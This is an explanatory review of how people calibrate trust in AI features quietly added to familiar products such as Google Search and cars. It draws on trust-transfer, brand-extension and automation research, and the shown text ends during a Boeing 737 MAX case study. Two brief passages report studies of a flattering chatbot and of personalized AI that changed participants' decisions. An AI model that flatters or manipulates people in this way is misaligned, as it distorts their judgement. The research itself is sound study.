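# Trust calibration when AI features are added quietly to familiar products

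## What calibrated trust means, and how AI features arrive unannounced

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs. Research on calibration developed through studies of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who had to decide when to leave a task to automation and when to take over. Consumers now face the same decision because search engines, cars, office software, medical records and household devices keep gaining machine-learning features, often through an update or a default setting that users barely notice. It is an open question whether people rely on these features more than their accuracy warrants and, if so, whether they do it because they trust the old product or its brand.

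For most of the past twenty years, someone who typed a question into Google got a list of links to pages written by other people and chose among them. Now many searches put machine-written text, labeled AI Overview, above the links. The search box and logo are still the familiar ones. Google first offered the feature in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment, and in March 2024 began testing it on some users in ordinary searches, according to the trade site Search Engine Land. Two months later it went to everyone in the United States. Reid, Google's vice president for search, introduced it in *Generative AI in Search* (2024) by recalling 25 years of work on search and on "information you can trust".

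Google announced the change in a blog post that people using Search had no reason to read. A quiet addition here means a function that a company adds or changes without the user choosing it or being clearly told about it. *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (2026), a Common Sense Media guide for parents, similarly says that Google has been "quietly changing" how people find information.

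### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a user's belief that a product or function will do what they need when its failure could hurt them. Reliance is the act of accepting an output, or leaving a task to the function, without checking. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose vocabulary researchers still use, argued for distinguishing the two. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which they call trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, while someone in a hurry may accept an answer they half doubt.

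Over-reliance is relying on a function when its error rate makes checking or refusing the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong for this kind of question, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the time or effort a check takes. If a check would catch the error, it is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose that generated answers are wrong 2 times in 100 for both shop hours and drug doses. A trip to a closed shop wastes 30 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, and a one-minute check is not worth making. A wrong dose can put someone in hospital, so the same check is worth making, and a person who accepts both answers unchecked over-relies on the function only for the dose.

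Older work calls this failure misuse. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See give equal weight to the opposite failure, disuse, and cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A study that looks only for misuse will miss failures of this second kind.

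A mental model should guide the user between the two. This is the user's working picture of what a function does, when it acts and where it fails. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that calibrated trust depends on such a model, and that people without one fall back on prior attitudes and superficial cues. They draw on the literature on teaching and report no new experiment, but their argument fits the search case well. The twenty-year user has a good mental model of a list of links, knowing that some pages are bad and that the name of the site helps to tell which. But that model doesn't account for a fluent sentence that none of the linked pages supports.

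### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability by three properties.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. Someone who thinks a function is right 99% of the time overtrusts it if it is right only 90% of the time.

*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Suppose a phone's maker replaces its dictation model, and accuracy drops from 98 correct words in 100 to 80. If the owner's trust hardly changes and they keep sending messages without rereading them, resolution is poor.

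*Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the product at the right time. A driver has low functional specificity if, after years of dependable cruise control, he also trusts the car's new lane-keeping because "the car is good". Lee and See add temporal specificity, which means that trust should also fall when conditions such as heavy rain make the same function worse.

Calibration can look good while the other two are poor. A user might trust both functions of a product at 90% when one is right 99% of the time and the other 81%. That trust matches the average accuracy of the two functions but is wrong for each, so the user will check the more accurate one too much and the less accurate one too little.

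A quietly added feature damages the resolution and specificity of users' trust. People can trust two functions differently only if they know there are two, and Lee and See suggest that this may take specific information about each function and mode. To adjust their trust after a change in capability, they need some sign of the change. An unlabelled function in a familiar place provides neither the information nor the sign. Lee and See also sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Someone who has used search engines for twenty years knows a lot about how ranked links perform, but very little of that knowledge applies to generated text, which is also produced by a different process.

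None of this shows whether users will trust a new feature too much or too little. If the feature is better than the old product, a user who trusts both equally will trust the feature too little. Lee and See report that, in research on trust between people, general and specific trust do not seem to be reliably related, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that trust in a company extends to each of its features.

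### What separates a learned feature from ordinary software

A learned feature is a product function whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a fault is usually a specific mistake in one of them. The fault recurs each time the same input is given, so engineers can describe it, list it as a known issue and fix it, and users can learn to work around it.

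The errors of a learned feature are statistical. Its makers can estimate how often it goes wrong over a large set of test inputs, but they can't list in advance the inputs on which it will fail. The error rate also varies with the input. The feature may answer common questions well and rare ones badly, and a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Google's help page for the feature, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to ask several versions of their question. After retraining, a new version can be better on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled.

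Personal experience is a weak guide to how reliable an AI feature is. If a feature is wrong 5% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 60% of new users (0.95 to the tenth power) would get no errors in their first ten tries, and some of the others might not recognise the errors they got. Experience is an even weaker guide when errors cluster in unusual questions, because a long run of good answers to everyday questions is little evidence of how the feature handles unusual ones.

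### How the features arrive

New functions reach familiar products by four main routes. They are ordered here by how well informed and how able to refuse they usually leave the user, from most to least. The order is rough because practice differs between companies.

An **over-the-air update** is a software change that the maker sends to a product remotely after sale. Owners commonly see a prompt and release notes, and can often delay the installation. If they refuse the update, they also miss any security fixes it contains.

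**New model year under an old name.** The buyer gets a manual and can decline to buy. But the car has the same name as the one they drove for the last ten years, and few people read a manual for a car they think they know. Someone who rents or borrows the car may get no explanation at all. The important function on both this route and the previous one is partial automation, driver assistance that steers and controls speed together while the driver must supervise throughout. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

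With a **default-on setting**, the company switches a function on and leaves users to find the switch. In August 2026 Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its system for handing out and collecting schoolwork (ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, 2026). In early November it said the tools would instead be off by default in the coming months, and administrators could turn each one on. A function added this way can be refused, but the person who controls the setting may be an administrator rather than the user.

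**Change on the company's servers.** When a company changes a product on its own servers, users have nothing to install and no old version to keep. AI Overviews arrived this way. Google classes them as a core feature that users cannot turn off. Its systems select which searches get one, and a user who wants only links can apply a "Web" filter after each search. Later changes can be even harder to see. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google stopped showing which Gemini model was running in AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine. At about the same time, Google gave one tier of paying subscribers a model previously limited to a higher tier. It confirmed both changes after an outside observer had spotted them. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, in the same month, the AI Mode button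 on the home page began to toggle between ordinary search and the chat interface. Users can at least see what that button does, whereas a change of model behind an unlabelled header is a real case of the dictation example above. Schwartz's report on the label change does not indicate whether the answers got better or worse.

Users can also be free to refuse an AI feature in principle but lose too much by doing so. When New York and Los Angeles schools restricted generative AI in the autumn of 2026, Google's position was that schools which banned it would also lose Google Search. Its vice president for education said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Tangermann (2026), in an angry opinion piece titled *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, counters that Google could build an AI-free version trivially easily. Events in Los Angeles give that claim some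 support. The school district removed AI Overviews from its own devices in mid-November, probably with a third-party tool, as ABC News reported. The district didn't announce the change either, and it surprised parents and pupils.

Former Google employee Tracy Pizzo offered a legal explanation in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Pizzo said a judge had just dismissed publishers' antitrust suits after treating search and AI as one integrated product, and an off switch for schools would be evidence that the two can be separated. Antitrust experts who spoke to NPR were not entirely convinced but didn't rule it out. If Pizzo is right, a company can have reasons unrelated to users for blurring the distinction between an old product and a new function, and functional specificity depends on that distinction.

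### Measuring trust is not measuring over-reliance

Much of the research on whether people trust AI too much measures something else, often how much trust they report. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) showed short videos about facial recognition in policing to 711 people and in payments to 227, then gave them a nine-item trust questionnaire. They used the answers to set score ranges, on the view that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. Participants never used the systems, and the researchers didn't measure how often either system was right. The paper presents the scale as a first assessment that needs interpreting in context, which is fair. But complete trust in a system that almost never fails may be reasonable, and the scores alone can't distinguish it from overtrust.

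People can even behave in the opposite way to what their stated attitudes suggest. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire about complacency towards automation, then had them watch for automation failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on complacency caught 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%.

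The other common method of measuring trust is to count how often people accept the machine's suggestions. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise software researchers, some of them employed by companies that sell such assistants, for treating the share of accepted suggestions as trust. Time pressure, the task and the stakes all affect acceptance, and many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) find that some studies use the same count to measure trust and others use it to measure reliance.

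How often a user accepts an AI's suggestions is weak evidence of over-reliance unless researchers know which suggestions were correct. Suppose a user accepts 90 of 100 suggestions. If 70 were correct, the user accepted at least 20 wrong ones. If 90 were correct, the user may have accepted exactly those 90, or may have accepted 80 correct suggestions and 10 wrong ones while rejecting 10 correct ones. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these two cases, so researchers need to know whether each suggestion was correct. They also need to know whether checking it would have been worth the effort.

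Benk and Sokol go further and argue that calibration requires a known right answer and a stable standard, and that many real decisions have neither. This objection is strong for a search like "should I change jobs" but much weaker for drug doses, shop hours or whether a car is drifting out of its lane, where someone can establish the correct answer. A more practical worry, for products that change on a server, is that a researcher may measure a model's accuracy in spring and the company may replace that model by autumn.

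To show over-reliance, a study would have to let people use a function whose errors the researchers already knew, and record which errors people accepted when they had good reason to check. It would also have to compare the same function, with the same errors, under a familiar name and an unknown one to show that the brand caused the over-reliance.

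## How trust in a brand or product passes to a new function

Trust transfer theory is the usual basis for expecting a familiar name to change how people treat an unfamiliar function. Researchers developed it around 2000 to explain online shopping, at a time when many people had to decide whether to buy from websites they had never heard of.

### Source, target and link

According to trust transfer theory, people extend trust from a source they already trust to a target they know little about. The closer the relationship between the two seems, the more of that trust they extend. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, argued that people judge closeness by whether the two seem to deal with each other (perceived interaction) and whether they seem alike (perceived similarity).

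In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) use research on how people see groups to explain how trust transfers. Someone who sees several things as one group quickly forms an impression of the group, then interprets new information to fit it. If they decide that one member is trustworthy, they tend to assume the others are too.

In Stewart's experiment, a link from one website to another made people more likely to think the two organisations were similar and did business together, and those perceptions raised their trust in the linked site. A picture of a building on a shop's website also raised people's stated intention to buy there. Stewart's explanation was that the picture made people associate the site with physical shops, which they already trusted.

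Stewart and Zhang asked people to shop for a laptop using two sites: a computing magazine that people in earlier tests had trusted and an unknown vendor. Participants saw either no link between the sites, a link labelled as advertising, or a link labelled as a partnership. In a pretest with 114 usable responses, people who saw either link rated the interaction between the sites 7.59 points higher than those who saw none. The partnership label added only 1.80 points over the advertising label. Perceived interaction predicted trust in the vendor (a coefficient of 0.21), and trust predicted intention to buy (0.29), but perceived similarity did not predict trust. The pretest therefore supports the role of interaction in Stewart's account of closeness, but not that of similarity, and it gives only weak evidence that the kind of link matters much.

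A company that adds an AI feature to its own product creates a much closer link than any of these. AI Overviews share a page, a search box and a logo with Google's ordinary results, so the theory predicts that a lot of trust will pass to them. That trust may be reasonable, because a company with a reputation to lose has a reason to test what it releases, so its name is some evidence that a new function is reliable. But the evidence is weak if the old product's record reveals little about the errors the new function makes.

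The theory also assumes that people recognise the target as something new. A person who hasn't noticed that generated text differs from a list of links simply goes on trusting the search engine, so no trust is transferred. This can look the same as trust transfer, but telling people about the function would help only those who hadn't noticed the difference.

### Fit between the brand and the new product

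Marketing researchers have studied a similar process in brand extensions, where a company uses an established name to enter a new product category, as when a camera maker starts selling photocopiers. Aaker and Keller, in *Consumer Evaluations of Brand Extensions* (1990), tested reactions to 20 possible extensions of six well-known brands. People liked an extension more when they both thought highly of the original brand and saw a fit between the two kinds of product. They also liked it more when the new product did not seem too easy to make.

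Later researchers disagreed about how brand quality and fit combine. Bottomley and Holden (2001), in *Do We Really Know How Consumers Evaluate Brand Extensions?*, reanalysed the original study together with seven replications and drew several general conclusions. Echambadi, Arroniz and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical Generalizations From Brand Extension Research*, showed that part of that reanalysis was mathematically wrong. When they analysed the same data again, brand quality and fit had an effect only in combination. A good brand name therefore helps a new product mainly when the product seems to belong with the brand. Fit plays roughly the same role here as closeness does in Stewart's theory.

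Users can see a new function as a good fit for a brand even when the brand's record is a poor guide to the function's reliability. Generated answers, for example, fit a search engine well in purpose, since people use both to answer questions, but poorly in how they work. A user who judges fit by purpose will extend trust from the search engine to the generated answers, even though the search engine's reliability is weak evidence that the answers are reliable.

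In a second study, Aaker and Keller examined how companies can overcome people's doubts about a brand extension. Giving details of the new product worked better than reminding people what they liked about the original brand. Google relied on the reminder when it introduced AI Overviews, citing its long record in search. Going by Aaker and Keller's results, that approach is less persuasive to people who have doubts, and it also tells them less about the new feature.

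### When AI is a second source of trust

When a company adds AI to a familiar product, people may draw on both their trust in the product and their existing opinions of AI, and the two can conflict. Renner, Lins and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Convergence and its Moderating Effect on Multi-Source Trust Transfer*, interviewed 25 vehicle users in Germany about cars and self-driving. From these interviews, which averaged 15 minutes, they proposed three moderators, or factors that strengthen or weaken the transfer of trust from each source.

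*Control* refers to whether the AI seems to be in charge of the driving, rather than the driver and the car's ordinary machinery. If it does, trust in AI should matter more than trust in the car, and otherwise the reverse should hold.

*Accessibility* is how far people can observe each source while they use the product. Lane-keeping and speed control stay in the background, and one participant said that "the AI behind it I probably would not perceive". Renner and colleagues propose that trust in the car then dominates. This proposal bears most directly on quiet additions, because leaving a function unlabelled also makes the AI less observable. If the proposal is right, people who distrust AI would apply little of that distrust to a function they can't see, and would judge it by the product it belongs to.

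*Share of value creation* is how much each company seems to contribute to what makes the product useful. Here the pattern reversed, which surprised the researchers. With modest driver assistance, participants gave more weight to the AI supplier because they credited it with the new functions. With highly automated cars, they gave more weight to the carmaker because they expected it to have learned AI by then or to have bought a company that had. A driver might therefore judge a lane-keeping function both by trust in the car as a machine and by trust in a software supplier.

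Renner and colleagues say they did not test these hypotheses. Interviews can reveal considerations that a questionnaire would have missed, but they can't show how common those considerations are, especially when the participants average 29 years old and three-quarters have a higher education. They also can't show that a consideration changes behaviour, since people often give reasons for their trust that had little to do with forming it. The interviews also differed from a quiet addition because the interviewers first made sure that everyone understood what autonomous vehicles were, then asked about the merging of AI and cars. This got participants thinking about the AI in a way that the owner of a newly updated car may not be.

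### Experiments that change the brand

Experiments can show that a name causes trust by changing only the name or what people believe about it. Surveys comparing the owners of different makes of car can't isolate the name's effect, because the cars and the owners differ too.

In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) introduced 519 people online to a car that drives itself in some conditions and hands back control in others. They varied whether the system was described as having low or high reliability, and whether its brand was described as having a below-average, average or above-average reputation. Both affected how much people said they trusted the system. People who enjoy thinking things through (those with a high "need for cognition") made more use of the reliability information than others did. This suggests that people use a brand partly as a shortcut,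 and that brand effects should be larger when people have no reliability figures, as is normal with a new feature in a phone or a search engine.

Another experiment kept even the brand name constant. Researchers writing in The Conversation describe telling half of their respondents that Toyota ranked second on a list, to present it as highly innovative, and the other half that it ranked sixth. The second group saw more risk in driverless Toyotas and had less intention to buy one. Since everyone judged the same company, the difference must come from its reputation and not from, say, having owned one of its cars.

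The closest experiment to the search case predates generated answers. Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009), in *Brand and its effect on user perception of search engine performance*, showed 32 people results under the names of Google, MSN, Yahoo! and a search engine built locally. The results had the same content and layout under all four names, but average relevance ratings differed by 25% between the best-rated and worst-rated engines, according to the conference paper, *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*. Performance and placement therefore cannot explain the gap. But 32 people is a small sample, and the highest and lowest of four averages will differ somewhat by chance. Someone who rates a result as relevant may also check it.

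*In companies we trust* (Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study of AI services in general, though not an experiment on brands. It surveyed 503 Danes about companies they had recently used, from a list of 23 that included grocers, mobile operators and streaming services. Participants imagined that the company was about to introduce an AI service that made either recommendations or decisions for them, such as renewing subscriptions. They then rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to use it.

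People who trusted a company more were more willing to use its AI, but this association was about half as strong when the AI made decisions on its own as when it only made recommendations. Based on the coefficients, one standard deviation more trust was associated with about 0.53 points more willingness to use the recommending service and 0.25 points more for the deciding service. In a check with 81 other people, the deciding service seemed a worse fit with the company than the recommending one, and the difference was largest for the company each person trusted most. That agrees with the research on brand extensions.

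Company trust by itself explained only 3.9% of the variation in willingness. The link is also a correlation, and satisfied customers might trust a company and want its new services for the same reason. Frank and colleagues also note as a limitation that they told everyone the services used AI. Outside a survey, people often don't know this, and 36% of the answers about past use were "maybe".

### From stated trust to behaviour

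None of these four studies recorded whether anyone relied on a function. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, describes people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, some labels lowered stated trust in a flattering chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people.

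*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured whether people changed a decision after talking with an AI. Participants approved or rejected an expert's view, talked with one of several versions of the AI, and then decided again. The versions differed in how warm they were and how much they tailored their replies. Between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection, depending on the version. Of the several kinds of trust measured, only belief in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, with a coefficient of 0.209, compared with 0.479 for the participant's earlier position. Participants who knew more about AI also relied on it more.

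The warmth in that experiment was a chatbot's, not a company's, so applying the result to brands takes some guesswork. If the result does carry over, a brand would increase reliance less if people merely liked it than if they thought its products worked well. A reputation for good engineering or accurate search results would then be the main concern.

### When distrust passes the other way

Transfer can also hurt the old product. In an earlier paper, *Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites*, Stewart based the idea of trust transfer on psychologist Fritz Heider's 1958 cognitive balance theory, which holds that people are uncomfortable with attitudes that clash. Someone who trusts a search engine but distrusts AI faces such a clash when the search engine starts using AI to write answers. They can resolve it by trusting the answers, trusting the search engine less,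 or deciding that the two are largely unrelated.

Stewart and Zhang considered two hypotheses about how trust passes between a well-known member of a pair and an unknown one. In the first, people form their impression of the pair from whichever member they meet first, so someone who meets the unknown one first may come to trust the well-known one less. In the second, trust always passes from the better-known member to the less-known one, whatever the order. With a quiet addition, people nearly always know the old product first, so both hypotheses predict that trust will mostly pass from the product to the new function. The exception is someone whose first phone or search account already includes the AI.

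The Danish survey shows that distrust of AI can at least keep trust in a brand from passing to a new function. Willingness averaged 3.78 for the service that made recommendations and 2.71 for the one that made decisions. Frank and colleagues suggest that a company might do better to sell highly autonomous AI under a separate name, as Google's parent Alphabet did with Waymo, its self-driving car company. They did not measure whether hearing about a company's AI made people think worse of the company, but marketing research offers some evidence that it might not. In the experiment reported in *The reciprocal effects of extension quality and fit on parent brand attitude*, even poor or badly fitting extensions left people's opinion of the parent brand unchanged or slightly better.

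That finding is somewhat reassuring for companies but less so for users, because a brand that keeps its reputation after a bad extension can lead people to trust the next one. The finding may not hold for search engines, however. Buyers can ignore a separate product in a shop, but a wrong answer at the top of every search is harder to separate from the search engine itself.

### How borrowed trust changes with use

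A person's trust in a brand is only a starting point for their trust in a new function. *The More You Know* (2019), on automated driving, notes that drivers learn what a system can do both from information they get beforehand and from using it. A small calculation shows how these two sources combine and how each can go wrong separately.

Suppose a user's belief about a function's reliability is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). It works like a tally of *a* successes and *b* failures, and the user's best estimate of reliability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success the user sees adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*. A user who transfers a lot of trust from the brand starts at Beta(99, 1), as if they had seen 99 successes in 100 uses, and estimates 0.99. A user with no opinion starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every level of reliability as equally likely.

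The function is right 90% of the time, so it fails 5 times in 50 uses. A user may notice every failure, or may notice only one and count the others as successes. The last column uses the earlier rule for when a check is worth making. It gives the smallest loss, as a multiple of the effort of checking, at which the user would think a check worthwhile. This is 10 at the true error rate.

| Starting belief | Failures noticed | Estimate after 50 uses | Loss at which the user starts to check |
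|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(99, 1), borrowed trust | 5 of 5 | 0.960 | 25 times the cost |
| Beta(99, 1), borrowed trust | 1 of 5 | 0.987 | 75 times the cost |
| Beta(1, 1), no opinion | 5 of 5 | 0.885 | 9 times the cost |
| Beta(1, 1), no opinion | 1 of 5 | 0.962 | 26 times the cost |

Unnoticed failures inflate trust even when the user has no opinion of the brand. After 50 uses, a user with no opinion of the brand who misses four failures in five has a confidence of 0.962, while a user who has a lot of trust borrowed from the brand but notices every failure has a confidence of 0.960. A researcher who measured only their confidence at that point, or only how often they checked, could not tell which of them trusted the brand.

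More experience corrects for trust borrowed from the brand, but not for failures the user never notices. After 1,000 uses in which the user notices every failure, borrowed trust has almost worn off and the estimate is 0.908. If the user notices only one failure in five, the estimate after 1,000 uses is 0.981 with borrowed trust and 0.979 without it. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites similar findings that users were insensitive to a system's reliability unless they had feedback or an accurate description of it.

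The result depends on how firmly the user holds the borrowed trust. Beta(9.9, 0.1) also starts at 0.99 but counts as only 10 earlier uses, so it falls to 0.915 after 50 uses if the user notices every failure. Both users would say "I trust this brand 99%" at the start, so we can't tell them apart by that rating. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they think are easy, so one obvious mistake may undo more borrowed trust than the model predicts.

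However, whether a person notices failures probably depends on their trust, although the model treats the two as separate. A person who trusts the brand has less reason to check, so they miss more failures and their trust stays high. The brand could then matter long after its direct effect should have worn off. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the brand experiments ran long enough, with real errors to find, to test it.

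### Other reasons people rely on a function

People would often use an AI feature in a familiar product whatever they thought of the brand, because they don't have to install anything or open an account. This convenience can explain why someone reads Google's generated answer when a better one might be a few clicks away on another site, but it can't by itself explain why they believe what they read.

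People may accept an answer they doubt to save effort when the matter is small and checking is tedious. This isn't necessarily over-reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews research that supports the role of effort. Interfaces that force people to think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance, but they also require more effort. How much an explanation helps also depends on how hard it is to use.

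Placement and presentation may also affect trust. An AI Overview appears above the links, where many people start reading. The same review reports that citations can raise trust in an AI's answer even when the cited sources support it weakly. An unknown company can add citations as easily as Google can, so people may trust an answer too much because of its citations rather than its brand.

People may trust a new function because it performs well rather than because they trust the brand or product. Companies would prefer this explanation, and sometimes it must be right. Everett and colleagues describe perceived ability as a key predictor of trust in an AI system. If a function is right 99% of the time on the questions people ask it, its performance is enough to explain why they rely on it heavily. Performance explains over-reliance much less well, though successes on easy questions may lead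 people to trust the function on hard ones.

An experiment could separate these explanations. If the brand is responsible, people should accept more wrong answers under a trusted logo than under an unknown one, even when the text and its position are the same. If placement is responsible, moving the answer below the links should reduce acceptance under both logos. If the effort of checking is responsible, a one-click check should also reduce acceptance under both logos, and people who accept an answer unchecked should often admit that they doubt it. Several causes could also act together, and the logo might then matter most when checking is hard.

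Jansen and colleagues made the first of these changes, but they measured ratings rather than reliance and used links rather than generated answers. Records of how people used Google before and after May 2024 can't replace such an experiment, because the name stayed the same while the position, the effort and the quality of the answers all changed together.

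## When users do not know the function is there

Users can rely too much on a new function because they misjudge it, or because they don't know it exists and so have never judged it. Trust transfer can explain only the misjudgement. Users who have never noticed the function may have a quite accurate opinion of the product as it was before the function was added.

Users who do not know a function exists cannot easily learn from experience how reliable it is. Suppose a search engine has given someone 990 good results in 1,000 searches. The company then adds a function that handles one search in five and is right 90% of the time, while the old one stays right 99% of the time. After 100 more searches, a user who thinks there is only one function has seen about 1,087 good results in 1,100, and expects the next result to have a 98.8% chance of being right. Someone who kept separate tallies would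 have seen the new function fail twice in its first 20 uses. In the earlier calculation, a user who noticed every failure eventually lost the extra trust that came from the brand. Here, even a user who notices every failure will, over thousands of searches, lower their estimate only towards 97.2%, the average for the two functions together.

But not knowing about a function leads to over-reliance only when it runs automatically. If people have to switch it on, those who don't know about it won't use it, so the result is disuse.

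### What drivers know about their own cars

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands studied whether drivers know about three common functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Lane keeping assistance steers to keep the car in its lane. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver when the car drifts.

*I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) reanalyses an online survey of 838 licensed drivers. For each function, drivers could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know if I use it". About 6.4% didn't know if they used adaptive cruise control, 3.7% were unsure about lane keeping and 2.6% about lane departure warning. People who were unsure about one function were often unsure about others.

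The researchers divided each group's share of the unsure drivers by its share of the whole sample, so a ratio above 1 means the group is over-represented among unsure drivers. Across the three functions, the ratio was 1.63 to 2.45 for people who drove less than 5,000 km a year, 1.73 to 2.93 for people without their own car, and 1.37 to 1.74 for drivers aged 18 to 29. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that people who drive little have fewer chances to learn by trying things out. However, these ratios are based on small numbers. Only 22 people were unsure about lane departure warning, and eight of them had no car.

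"I don't know" also identifies only people who realise they don't know. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for people who were wrong without realising it. It surveyed 1,487 Americans who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later, all of them models that a Consumer Reports catalogue listed as having both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these drivers, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. Most respondents were "very" or "fully" confident in their answers, and slightly more were confident about lane keeping (77.5%) than about adaptive cruise control (73.4%), although they were wrong about lane keeping more often.

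The age of the car was one of the strongest predictors of accuracy. In the researchers' model, accuracy about lane keeping was roughly 61% for owners of 2021 cars and over 90% for owners of 2025 cars. The driver's age and gender did not predict accuracy, which fits poorly with the earlier result for young drivers, though the two surveys asked different questions. People who had driven the same car for longer were more confident but not detectably more accurate. This is worrying because it suggests that long use of a familiar product can make people surer of what it contains without improving their knowledge of it.

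Drivers who were confident and right most often explained their confidence by saying they had used the function. Those who were confident and wrong cited use or a dealer's explanation less often and were more likely to choose "I don't know." Among drivers who doubted their answer, those who were wrong were more likely to have never tried the function or received any information about it. Mohammad and colleagues therefore recommend a guided first use. That seems sensible, but the survey can't show that use produces awareness, since people also have to know about a function before they can decide to use it.

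Because every car in the sample should have had both functions, the only possible mistake was to answer "no", and anyone who guessed "yes" counted as right. The survey therefore couldn't identify drivers who think their car has a function it lacks, which is the more dangerous mistake if they wait for the car to brake. The researchers also didn't inspect the cars, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right. But they recruited participants online, who may know more about technology than the average owner, in which case the true error rate would be higher.

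These figures are good evidence that many people don't know what their car can do, but they are only indirect evidence of over-reliance. A driver who thinks the car has no adaptive cruise control will not switch it on. In cars where lane keeping is already on when the driver sets off, it is more like a quietly added feature. A driver who doesn't know about it might feel the wheel move and blame the road.

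### Wrong about which function is active

Users who know that a function exists can still be wrong about whether it is on. Researchers call this mode confusion, and some also use the term for overlooking a mode entirely.

A driver who has ordinary cruise control on but believes it is adaptive will expect the car to slow down behind a lorry. It won't, because ordinary cruise control holds a set speed whatever the traffic does. Mohammad and colleagues suspect that the similarity between the two systems, along with brand names such as "Smart Cruise" and "Intelligent Cruise", is why drivers in the 838-person survey were least sure about adaptive cruise control. Their later paper cites earlier work in which drivers did not know whether automation was engaged.

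*Airbus A320-111*, an entry in the US Federal Aviation Administration's library of instructive accidents, describes the crash of an Air Inter flight near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot had one mode for setting the angle of descent and another for setting the rate, and both used the same knob and display window. In the angle mode, the crew's setting would have appeared as "-3.3". In the rate mode, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times as fast as a 3.3-degree path requires at 150 knots. The plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 people.

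Investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had used the wrong mode but could not prove it. A label near the number showed which mode was active. The two pilots also communicated badly, and the plane had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground. Later displays showed the same speed setting as "-3300".

An experiment suggests that the mistake was easy to miss. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 working airline pilots to fly simulated landings in the angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the speed mode, and 10 of the 12 failed to notice the fast descent before the plane was well off its path, even though their job at that moment was to monitor the descent. Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade cite a 2013 FAA finding that pilots were still making such errors.

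### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots who moved from the older Boeing 737 to the 737 MAX got a new automatic function that their manuals did not describe. Much of what is known about it comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is very critical of Boeing but quotes many of the company's internal emails.

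In 2011, to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus plane, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 rather than design a new plane. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Engine thrust could then push the nose up further and bring the plane closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. During a test manoeuvre that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have stayed smooth.

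Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack passed a set threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. At first it worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly.

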